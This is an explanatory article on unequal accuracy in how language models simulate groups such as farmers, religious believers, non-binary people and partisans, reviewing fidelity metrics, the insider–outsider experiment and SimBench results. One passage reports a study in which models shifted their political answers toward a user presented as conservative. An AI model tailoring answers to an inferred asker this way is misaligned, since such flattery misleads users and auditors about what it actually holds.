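# Unequal accuracy in how AI models simulate different groups, and what it means for AI advisors

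## What it means for a language model to simulate a group well or badly

A town is in a dispute with upstream farmers over river water. A town official drafts an offer to pay the farmers to pump less in summer, and asks an AI model how they will react. The model predicts that most will accept, though the older ones will want a written guarantee. The official has no quick way to check this prediction.

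A request like this is an example of group simulation, which means asking a language model to answer or act as a member of a named group, or the group as a whole, would. Researchers use it to try out survey questions before they pay real respondents, and developers have built it into tools for mediators and defence officials. Models simulate some groups more accurately than others. If the official's model simulates townspeople well and farmers badly, its advice will be lopsided, and the official won't be able to tell from the wording of the reply.

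### From predicting text to speaking for a group

In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers give a language model the opening of a document, such as a news article or forum thread, and adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, argues that predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. To continue a forum argument plausibly, for example, the system has to simulate the participants, including their goals and ways of writing.

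Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing the Assistant's replies when they are helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as still a simulated character, which post-training has made more detailed, though they are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour this explains. If they are right, a chatbot that speaks as a farmer is a character playing another character. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?* that playing one character through another narrows the range of answers. They also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training simply makes output less varied, and their experiments do not show which is right.

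An identity prompt tells a model which group or person to speak as. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) gives a typical example: "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." This prompt makes some continuations more probable than others based on what the model learned about Democrats in training, since the prompt contains no information about them. Each answer is one sample from many possible answers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the process to improvised theatre, where the performer starts without a fixed part and the character takes shape during the scene. To simulate a whole group, researchers usually write many such prompts, varying details such as age, income and party, and count the answers.

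The counting assumes that the draws vary as people do, but in post-trained models they often hardly vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put the same survey question to the same simulated American 50 times, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For 57% of the pairs of person and question, all 50 answers were identical. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls. But it came far closer to the real survey when they asked it, in a single call, what share of the public would choose each answer than when they sampled its answers repeatedly. They also tested how well OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, could sample from simple made-up distributions. Its sampling error grew with each stage of post-training.

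*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved the simulation on questions where people largely agree and worsened it on questions where they are most divided. Disputes tend to involve questions of the second kind.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in several ways, which included telling the model which country the user came from, telling it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction brought the answers closest to the real national responses for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance by 0.073 on a scale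 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for role-play. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both reduced it by 0.019. On this evidence, the official in the water dispute was sensible to ask for a prediction.

### Fidelity and how to measure it

Fidelity is how closely the simulated answers or actions match those of the real group. Checking it requires ground truth, such as a survey, a record of what people did, or the judgement of the group's members. For a survey question, the simulation should match the response distribution, which is the share of the group that gives each possible answer.

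A common way to compare two response distributions is total variation distance. Take the difference between the real and the simulated share for each answer, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose 80% of the farmers would accept the offer and 20% would refuse, while the model predicts a split of 60% to 40%. The shares differ by 0.2 for each answer, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.2. This means a fifth of the simulated farmers would have to change their answer to match the real ones. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap.

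Interpreting the distance requires a baseline. In the experiment with GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.46 when they added up the answers of simulated individuals and 0.22 when the model described the distribution directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for direct descriptions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 American survey and measured an average distance of 0.142. Spreading the answers evenly over the options, which requires no knowledge of the group, scored 0.271 on the same questions, so the model's error was about half that of a blind guess.

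Total variation distance also ignores the order of the answers. If a model moves a tenth of a group from "strongly agree" to "agree", the distance is the same as if it had moved them to "strongly disagree". For ordered scales, researchers therefore often add the Wasserstein distance, which increases with how far the answers move along the scale.

The hope for simulating groups with language models comes largely from Argyle and colleagues (2023), who coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real human groups. They gave GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, thousands of short first-person descriptions based on real participants' answers to American election surveys, and had it complete a sentence about each person's vote. For the 2016 election, the simulated voters chose Donald Trump with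 an average probability of 0.432, compared with a share of 0.477 among the real participants. Argyle and colleagues concluded that a model contains many biases, and that a suitable description can bring out the one that belongs to a particular group. If that held generally, researchers could learn something about people before surveying them, or when surveying them isn't possible.

Later work has been less encouraging. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether models represent demographic groups and found that 29% reached a positive conclusion. Of those, 30% had neither tested several demographic categories nor looked at subgroups within one. Most of the papers that specified a population studied only the United States. A simulation that is accurate on average can also represent a population poorly. *Language models compress human preference geometry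 while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) distinguishes "political legibility" from fidelity to a population, since simulated citizens can divide along familiar party lines without showing the diversity of real ones.

### Three meanings of "out-group"

In social psychology, an in-group is a group someone belongs to and an out-group is one they don't. A model belongs to no human group, so every human group is an out-group to it. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the model out-group "by construction". The term "out-group" is useful for studying unequal accuracy only in narrower senses.

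The text a model learns from can portray a group as outsiders see it, because outsiders write much of the text about that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that online text is seldom labeled with its author's identity. A sighted person may well have written a sentence that mentions blind people, but an identity prompt that names blind people still draws on that sentence.

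A group can be the user's out-group, as the farmers are for the official and the townspeople are for the farmers. It can also have a culture far from the one that supplied most of the training text. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the uneven coverage of societies in web data. Across 59 countries, it found that simulations were more accurate for the wealthier and more technologically advanced ones.

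These senses don't always apply to the same group. Republicans are an out-group to an American Democrat who asks about them, but they have written a great deal of English text about themselves. Herders in Ethiopia may have left little trace in the training data, even though they are the in-group when one of them asks about the others. The inaccuracy also doesn't have to favour the user. If one of the farmers asks about the town, the model may describe the town's side better than the farmer's own.

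An outsider can still guess a group's views accurately. Amin and colleagues asked people and models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the guesses with ratings from at least 50 members of that group. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. People guessed less accurately about genders other than their own, especially women guessing about men. On a separate set of conversations, the models' error rose as the group became narrower, and people were better than most models at identifying which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. An official who consults a model about farmers' views should compare its accuracy with that of the alternative, which may be a guess from a colleague who has never farmed.

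### Opinions, favouritism and fairness of tone

A fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between two groups that the same model simulates. If the distance is 0.10 for townspeople and 0.25 for farmers, the gap is 0.15. Jian and colleagues caution that a model equally wrong about every group has no gap but is still a bad simulator, so they report average accuracy as well as evenness.

The accuracy gap between groups is separate from the political opinions a model expresses when nobody assigns it a role. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) separates the two by testing each model first without a persona and then under five assigned ones, including "Libertarian Left" and "Authoritarian Right". A model that leans left without a persona might still predict conservatives well, or predict the left badly. The lean is also hard to measure because it can change with who seems to be asking. In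 *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models shifted their answers to the right by 0.081 on average when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, and to the left by 0.010 when it presented the asker as left-wing.

Favouritism is a separate issue. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Almost all the base models, and some of the post-trained ones, wrote warmly about "us" and with hostility about "them". This shows how the text values groups, but whether a description of the farmers is hostile or friendly doesn't determine whether it forecasts their vote correctly.

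Courtesy is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints. An automated grader checks whether both sides get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic says it also wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, which comes close to fidelity. But the grader was another Claude model, and the scoring did not compare the answers with what members of either side believe.

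Suppose the official's model writes one paragraph for the town and one for the farmers. The paragraphs are equally long and respectful, and each gives its side's best arguments. The model then estimates that 60% of the farmers will accept the offer, when 20% would in a real vote. A grader checking for even treatment would find nothing wrong, but the official would go into the meeting with an estimate 40 percentage points too high.

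### The ways a portrait can fail

Fidelity scores show how far off a simulation is and leave open in what way. Five kinds of failure recur in discussions of the problem:

- Misportrayal is a simulation that resembles what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say.
- Flattening is the loss of the variety of views within a group, as when every simulated farmer objects to the same clause.
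- Compression makes groups look more alike than they are.
- Exaggeration makes groups look more different than they are.
- Convergence is a drift of one group's simulated answers toward those of a better-simulated group, so that the farmers begin to sound like the town.

One simulation can show several of these problems at once. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports simulated American publics that are more polarised between the parties than real ones (exaggeration) and less varied within each party (flattening).

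Published results disagree on whether models shrink or exaggerate the differences between groups. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2% of their error. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found exaggeration on identity-linked questions. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the attitudes that models simulate. The training stage may explain part of the disagreement. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions and found that the base models shrank the differences between six American groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained ones roughly doubled them. All six were open models of at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison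 on the large companies' strongest systems, because the companies do not release the base versions.

The direction of the error matters to the official as much as its size. If the model understates how much the farmers differ from the town, its advice would be to offer them whatever would satisfy the town, and if it exaggerates the difference, its advice might be that no offer is worth making.

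## Identity prompts compared with what insiders and outsiders write

If the official's model is wrong about the farmers in the water dispute, it might be repeating what townspeople tend to believe about them, or it might be making a different error. Wang and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. For every group they studied, they collected answers from members and from outsiders imitating a member, then checked which set the model's answers resembled.

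### How the experiment worked

The experiment had 3,200 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It covered 16 identities: Black, White and Asian people; women, men and non-binary people; Black women, Black men, White women and White men; Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z; and people with impaired vision, with an attention deficit disorder, or with no disability. For each identity, 100 members spoke for themselves and 100 outsiders spoke as if they were members.

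Four models then produced 100 answers per question for each identity, following prompts such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America." Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The others, Meta's Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, were small open models. Wizard Vicuna's developer had removed moralising replies from its training data. Wang and colleagues ran the models in July and August 2023, and the paper appeared in a journal in 2025.

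All the answers were free text. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two more asked for opinions on the political topics where the compared identities differed most in an election survey (for gender, these were immigration and gun regulation). Some participants also did judgement tasks, such as explaining whether an online message was toxic.

To compare the texts, Wang and colleagues first removed words that named the identity, so that a phrase like "as a woman" could not produce a match by itself. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each model answer x, they found the closest answer from a member and the closest from an outsider. The difference between the two distances shows which side is closer:

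Δ(x) = (distance to the closest member) − (distance to the closest outsider)

A positive average means the model wrote more like the outsiders. The researchers repeated the comparison with five other measures, including word overlap and the answers' ratings on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models make 24 comparisons per question.

### Results by identity

The models' answers about what life is like for White people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to insiders' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The count was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

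The pattern changed on the two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per identity. Non-binary people had the highest count, at 32, followed by people with impaired vision and Generation Z at 27 each, and women at 26. The count for White people dropped to 15. The effect disappeared on toxicity labelling, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because members and outsiders gave similar answers on those tasks and the identity prompt hardly changed what the models wrote.

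One of GPT-4's answers is an example of misportrayal. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". GPT-4 focused on blindness, although the question was about matters such as legal status and border security, on which a blind person can have the same range of opinions as anyone else.

All six measures use the same answers, so 23 of 24 amounts to far fewer than 23 independent confirmations, and a statistically significant difference can still be small. Members and outsiders often wrote similar answers. Outsiders tended to overstate how hard life is for the racial groups, and the models overstated it even more. GPT-4 did so more for White men and women than for Black men and women. An exaggeration like this can count as closer to the outsiders' view even though it matches neither members nor outsiders.

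Some participants may also have used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight of the 32 sets of human answers and flagged six of the 100 outsiders imitating non-binary people and two of the 100 non-binary participants. For women the figures were eight and none, but for men and Millennials the researcher flagged more members than outsiders. The suspect answers stayed in the data, and even a few could matter because one chatbot-written answer from an outsider could be the closest match for many of the model's answers. Nobody did this check for White people or people with impaired vision.

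### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues explain misportrayal through the training data. The argument has three steps:

1. Online text seldom records its author's identity, so an identity prompt draws on outsiders' writing as well as members'.
2. Outsiders write much of the text that mentions an identity, because people tend to mention one when it seems noteworthy, and one's own often doesn't.
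3. A model that continues such text will tend to describe the group as outsiders do.

This would explain why White people appear beside two marginalised groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom remark on their own race, so mentions of whiteness come disproportionately from others. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision do write about themselves, but other people also write about them often. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with racial identities, has a result that may be related. Its three models were largely consistent on how Black and Hispanic companions behave and differed most on White ones, with scores up to 20.6 points apart. That could happen if text seldom describes White people as White.

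The experiment tested only the last step, whether the output resembles outsiders' writing. It did not examine who wrote the training text, so the first two steps are plausible but untested. Another cause could produce similar output. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) cites research on risky decisions in which models came closer to what people expected others to do than to what individuals actually did. The paper itself suggests that models pick up shared beliefs about typical behaviour, which both group members and outsiders can hold.

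An experiment with names comes closest to testing the mechanism. Authors' names often appear beside their text, so a name should lead a model to draw on more writing by group members than a label does. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. For Black men and women, this usually moved the answers closer to those of group members, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. Names had less effect for White men and women. The name prompts were also worded differently ("You are" instead of "Speak from the perspective of"), which may account for part of the change.

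*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested all nine combinations of three ways of assigning the role and three ways of signalling identity on five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Names such as "Ms. Garcia" reduced stereotyped language and brought survey answers closer to those of real Americans. Presenting the identity as part of an interview also helped. The study didn't include outsiders' imitations for comparison, so it gives stronger evidence that these prompts help than of why they help. Names also don't show that someone is blind or non-binary, and non-binary personas had the least varied self-descriptions of all.

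### Why the answers lose variety

The second failure, flattening, was more uniform. All four models gave less varied answers than the group's members on every question, by nearly every measure. On the five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. When asked to answer as non-binary people, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One real participant, by contrast, described using both "he" and "they".

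Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which they argue rewards a model for giving the more likely output. Less common answers therefore disappear, and so do differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

This argument is weaker than the one about authorship. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model by −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ is how often a continuation occurs in the text and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is lowest when the two match, so the objective favours keeping a minority answer at its true frequency. For example, if 70% of non-binary writers mention one experience and 30% another, a model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 95% and 5% has a penalty of 0.93.

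Post-training is a more likely cause. Amin and colleagues compared matched versions of the Ministral 3 models and found that post-training cut the variance of their estimates about tenfold. The 2023 experiment showed that the answers were flat, but it can't separate the two causes because all four of its models had been tuned to follow instructions or chat.

Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance, did not make GPT-4's responses as varied as human ones on most measures. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. GPT-4 matched human variety on only one of four measures, and only at 1.4, where it wrote nonsense. That measure counts unusual words and word pairs, so nonsense scores well on it.

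More detailed characters don't solve the problem either. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. They compared the results with answers from 2,058 people by measuring coverage, the share of real respondents for whom at least one simulated person gave similar answers. Qwen3-32B scored 0.64. A version with extra training in role-play scored 0.56, and one with a further stage of reinforcement learning scored 0.38. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 helped little.

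Simulated answers can also vary in unrealistic ways. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, spread its answers more widely across the scale than the real respondents did, but its coverage was only 0.06. Most of its characters had combinations of answers that hardly any real person gave.

### The objection to identity labels

Another objection would apply even to an accurate simulation. Wang and colleagues argue that any identity prompt encourages essentialism, the belief that members of a social category share a fixed nature, because it treats the named identity as what decides the answer. When they asked GPT-4 how people would reply to a friend's post about moving to a new planet, it opened with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

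They also asked whether demographic labels are needed just to collect a wide range of ideas, such as the possible harms of a new app. They compared these labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short invented biographies. None of the four models needed demographic labels to reach its widest range, and the biographies usually produced the widest range. This is a good reason to drop the labels in brainstorming, but it doesn't help the official, who wants to know what farmers in particular think.

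The influence of an identity label on a model's answers seems to depend on what else the prompt contains. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to simulate 2,000 World Values Survey respondents from short demographic profiles. It measured how cleanly the answers separated into three socioeconomic groups, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they form distinct clusters. Real people scored −0.02 and simulated people 0.19. By contrast, when Xiao and colleagues used personas with 26 attributes, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements. The two studies also used different models and questions, so profile length is only one possible reason for the difference.

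Wang, Zhou and their co-authors then added life events from a long-running British survey and trained a small add-on for each of 100 simulated people. With Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the error in how much people within a group varied from 0.346 to 0.252. But giving the model randomly chosen events without the add-on reduced the error to 0.303, so some of the benefit may come from more detail of any kind.

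In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that adding detail to a persona is the wrong fix. They treat identity as a state that the situation brings out, because people act as a parent in one situation and an employee in another. For example, when a city tests the wording of a flood alert, a profile with the trait "distrusts authorities" misses that a resident who ignores the city's text may leave at once when a neighbour knocks. Harry and Feng offer a proof, under two assumptions, that no fixed profile can reproduce what is specific to a person in a situation.

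The proof seems to show less than that. In their alternative, a program chooses the active identity from the situation and stored facts about the person, but a fixed profile could list the same facts. Their tests don't settle the question, because every system tested, including their own, captured almost none of what was specific to each person's responses.

### Whether newer models repeat the result

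No one appears to have published an exact repeat of the 2023 experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulated participants, still relies on the 2023 experiment for the finding about outsiders. One obstacle is that the consent terms kept the human answers private, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to recruit both sets of people again. Several studies have tested parts of the comparison, mostly on small or older models.

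*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,250 real Reddit posts by disabled people with social media posts that AI models wrote while playing disabled people. Between 96% and nearly 100% of the posts from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral were positive in tone, while 53% of the real ones were negative. The real posts featured words such as "doctor", "job" and "pain", while the simulated ones featured "journey" and "grateful". Part of the contrast comes from the set-up, because the models had to introduce themselves, whereas people often go to these forums with a problem. Still, GPT-4o mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when it was playing someone who had it. The 2023 models had exaggerated the hardships of racial groups, so the error isn't always towards positivity.

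In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026), people said what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, and others guessed what members of various groups would see. A classifier then tried to identify the group from the words alone. It was right 49% of the time for real Republicans and Democrats, no better than chance, but 65% for people's guesses about the two parties and 90% for GPT-4o mini's guesses. The classifier was GPT-4o mini itself, but using Llama 3.2 instead gave a similar ordering. Here the model's guesses were more stereotyped than people's, rather than just a copy of them.

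In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five open models with 193 human raters. The models judged groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the raters did, and White heterosexual men more positively.

Newer reasoning features don't reliably improve accuracy. When Amin and colleagues switched on built-in reasoning in four models, the models' estimates of what non-binary people find toxic became less accurate. The reasoning traces suggest that the models applied a rule about toxicity instead of estimating how the group would react.

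This evidence suggests that flattening persists in open models still in use in 2026. It is unknown whether the strongest current models sound more like outsiders than like group members.

Wang and colleagues limited their claim to models trained in the usual way, and left open what would happen if the training text were linked to its authors' identities. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a commercial system that comes close to this. The company Semilattice grouped public text by author, trained 420 small add-ons to Google's Gemma 4 12B, each on a cluster of similar writers, and kept 400 of the add-ons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical cluster scored 0.775 at predicting survey answers that a model had extracted from the writers' text. But the system simulated shopkeepers and other small merchants who take card payments, and nobody asked outsiders to imitate them.

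## Religious, political and other groups in the SimBench benchmark

The experiment with insiders and outsiders covered race, gender, age and disability, but many disputes divide people by religion or political party. SimBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues released in October 2025, covers those groups too. It measures how closely a model matches a whole population's distribution of responses, and how much the match worsens when the prompt names a narrower group.

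### How SimBench scores a simulation

The benchmark combines 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. Some are opinion surveys, such as Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries. Others record choices between lotteries, ratings of jokes, or decisions about whom a self-driving car should save. Every question is multiple choice and in English, even where people originally answered in another language. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on these questions.

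The prompt tells the model that it is "a group of individuals with these shared characteristics". A post-trained model then estimates what percentage of that group would choose each option. For base models, the researchers use the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. The scores of post-trained models therefore measure the kind of estimate the town official asked for, not role-play by many simulated people.

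The score compares the model with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ uniform guess's distance)

Both are total variation distances from the real answers. A perfect match scores 100, a model as accurate as the uniform guess scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. Suppose again that 80% of the farmers would accept the offer. The uniform guess of 50% is 0.3 away. A model that predicts 60% is 0.2 away and scores 33, while one that predicts 30% is 0.5 away and scores −67.

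The formula fails when people's answers are spread evenly over the options, because the uniform guess is then exactly right and the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. A uniform guess still averages 0 across a dataset, but it scores better on questions that divide people than on questions where they agree.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. DeepSeek-R1, the best open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

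Accuracy also varied with the task. The best models scored about 60 on questions from American opinion surveys, but often did worse than a uniform guess on Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and the funniness of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from voicing unwelcome views, which would explain the low scores on the first two topics better than those on jokes. One exception was GPT-4.1's score of 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

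### The loss from naming a group

The test of narrower groups has 6,343 cases from five large surveys: Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, the European Social Survey, the International Social Survey Programme, and OpinionQA, a set of American questions from the Pew Research Center. Each group had at least 300 respondents. Hu and colleagues scored a model's answer for the general population, then added one attribute to the prompt, such as an age bracket, and scored its answer to the same question again. All five models in this comparison did worse once the prompt named a group.

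| Attribute named in the prompt | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 |
| Employment | −3.03 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Marital status | −1.80 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Religious practice clearly differs from the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from −11.5 to −8.3. The intervals for politics, religious affiliation and income overlap so much that the order of these three means little.

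These losses are smaller than they may look. The uniform guess was 0.362 away from the real answers on average in these cases, so a loss of 9.91 points adds roughly 0.036 to the distance, or about four more wrong answers per hundred simulated people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average distance was 0.183, so most of its error would remain even without the extra loss for religious practice.

Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differ most, and they treat the losses as a probable upper bound. This choice may also affect the order of the attributes. Suppose 80% of devout people and 20% of everyone else support a law, so that half the country supports it overall. A model that ignores the label and always answers 50% is right about the country but off by 30 percentage points for both groups. If 52% of men and 48% of women support the law, the same model is off by only 2 points for each.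 Religious practice could therefore top the table because it divides people more on these questions, even if models handle it no worse than gender. A model that exaggerated the divide would also lose points, and the table doesn't distinguish the two errors.

Each attribute type also covers much more than one faith or party. The surveys' political categories include American party membership, Europeans' self-placement on a left-right scale, and Latin Americans' support for the government or the opposition. An average over these can hide a difference between left and right. Hu and colleagues also named only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes would have produced groups with too few respondents, such as devout young women.

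A model that loses little accuracy when the prompt names a group can still simulate groups less accurately than a model that loses more. DeepSeek-V3 lost only 1.27 points, compared with 3.13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its average distance from the real groups was 0.218, worse than Claude's 0.183. DeepSeek had less accuracy to lose because it simulated the general population less well.

Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared the opinions that models expressed with those of 60 American demographic groups. People over 65 and widowed people were among the worst matches, whereas in SimBench, simulating groups defined by age or marital status reduced accuracy only slightly. The two results are compatible because a model's own opinions can differ from its estimates of a group's. The mismatch persisted when Santurkar and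 colleagues prompted the models to answer as a particular group, but those models were several generations older than those tested in SimBench.

### Evidence about particular faiths

Few studies compare how accurately models simulate followers of different religions, or devout people and occasional worshippers. The closest recent work does not measure these differences.

Protestants were one of the six American groups in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues. When the models answered as individual members, the base version of Olmo 3 32B came closer to the real answers than the post-trained version for all six groups. But the questions were all about economics, and the study included no other religion for comparison.

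*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) covers a much wider range of religious identities. It compares 14 identities in pairs, including Sunni and Shiite Muslims, Sikhs, Jehovah's Witnesses and atheists. It reports persistent asymmetries in the guidance that models give, which are evidence of favouritism rather than inaccuracy.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) surveyed 1,125 people on whether religious ideas, practices or leaders would come up naturally in conversations about everyday ethical questions. It also put such questions to language models, whose answers generally did not mention religion. The study did not test simulated believers, but if models also leave religion out when simulating them, this could help explain the large loss of accuracy for religious practice.

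A mediator between a Sunni and a Shiite community would therefore find no SimBench figure for either. Researchers should be able to get better evidence, because four of the five surveys record religious affiliation and the benchmark is public.

### Why post-training helps on some questions and hurts on others

The SimBench comparison of 13 base models with their post-trained versions may explain part of the difficulty with divided groups. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, which they measured with normalised entropy:

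H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log k

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose answer i, and k is the number of possible answers. The entropy H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Where people agreed most, post-training raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss at an H of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76% to 24% on a yes-or-no question.

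The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94 for averages over bins of similar questions, but single questions are much less predictable. When Hu and colleagues fitted a regression to the errors on individual questions, the dataset, the model and the level of disagreement together explained only 17% of the variation.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each stage of training rewards. Pre-training tends to preserve minority views. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely while limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. In the standard theory, the ideal outcome is a new distribution σ, which multiplies the old probability π of each reply x by a factor that grows with its reward r:

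σ(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(r(x) ÷ β)

A smaller β allows more drift. Suppose a base model answers "accept" 60% of the time and "refuse" 40%, and raters score "accept" one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds of "accept" over "refuse" are multiplied by about 7.4, which raises the share of "accept" to 92%. Refusals fall to 8%, although the raters may not have thought that refusing was wrong. The training method can make this worse, because it penalises giving replies that are rare under σ much more than leaving out a common one.

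This theory fits the case where a model answers many times as different people. But in SimBench, the post-trained models stated percentages, and raters could reward a reply such as "60% accept, 40% refuse" as a single answer. The theory needs a further step to explain why stated percentages would be too lopsided. For example, a habit of giving confident answers might carry over to estimates.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Base and post-trained models gave their answers by different methods, which may explain some of the difference. Base models also have an advantage on questions where opinion is divided, because a nearly uniform guess is close to correct there and requires no knowledge. The best base model scored 15.9, not far above a uniform guess.

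Grief-Albert and colleagues ranked pairs of groups by how different their answers were. The base models' ranking correlated with the real one at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models, so the base models had learned something about which groups resemble each other. But by total variation distance, the base models beat the uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

On average, post-training still raised the SimBench score by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues divide this into a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points from less spread-out predictions. Only the post-trained models stated percentages, so some of the gain may come from asking for them.

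The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 on SimBench. Ordinary post-training raised this to 16.6, while Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5. Ordinary post-training did best where people agree, whereas Centaur did better as disagreement grew.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a newer model, Chiron, partly on invented respondents whose answers match the averages and spreads in published experiments. They then had it predict effect sizes in studies left out of its training. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Chiron's average error was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general models.

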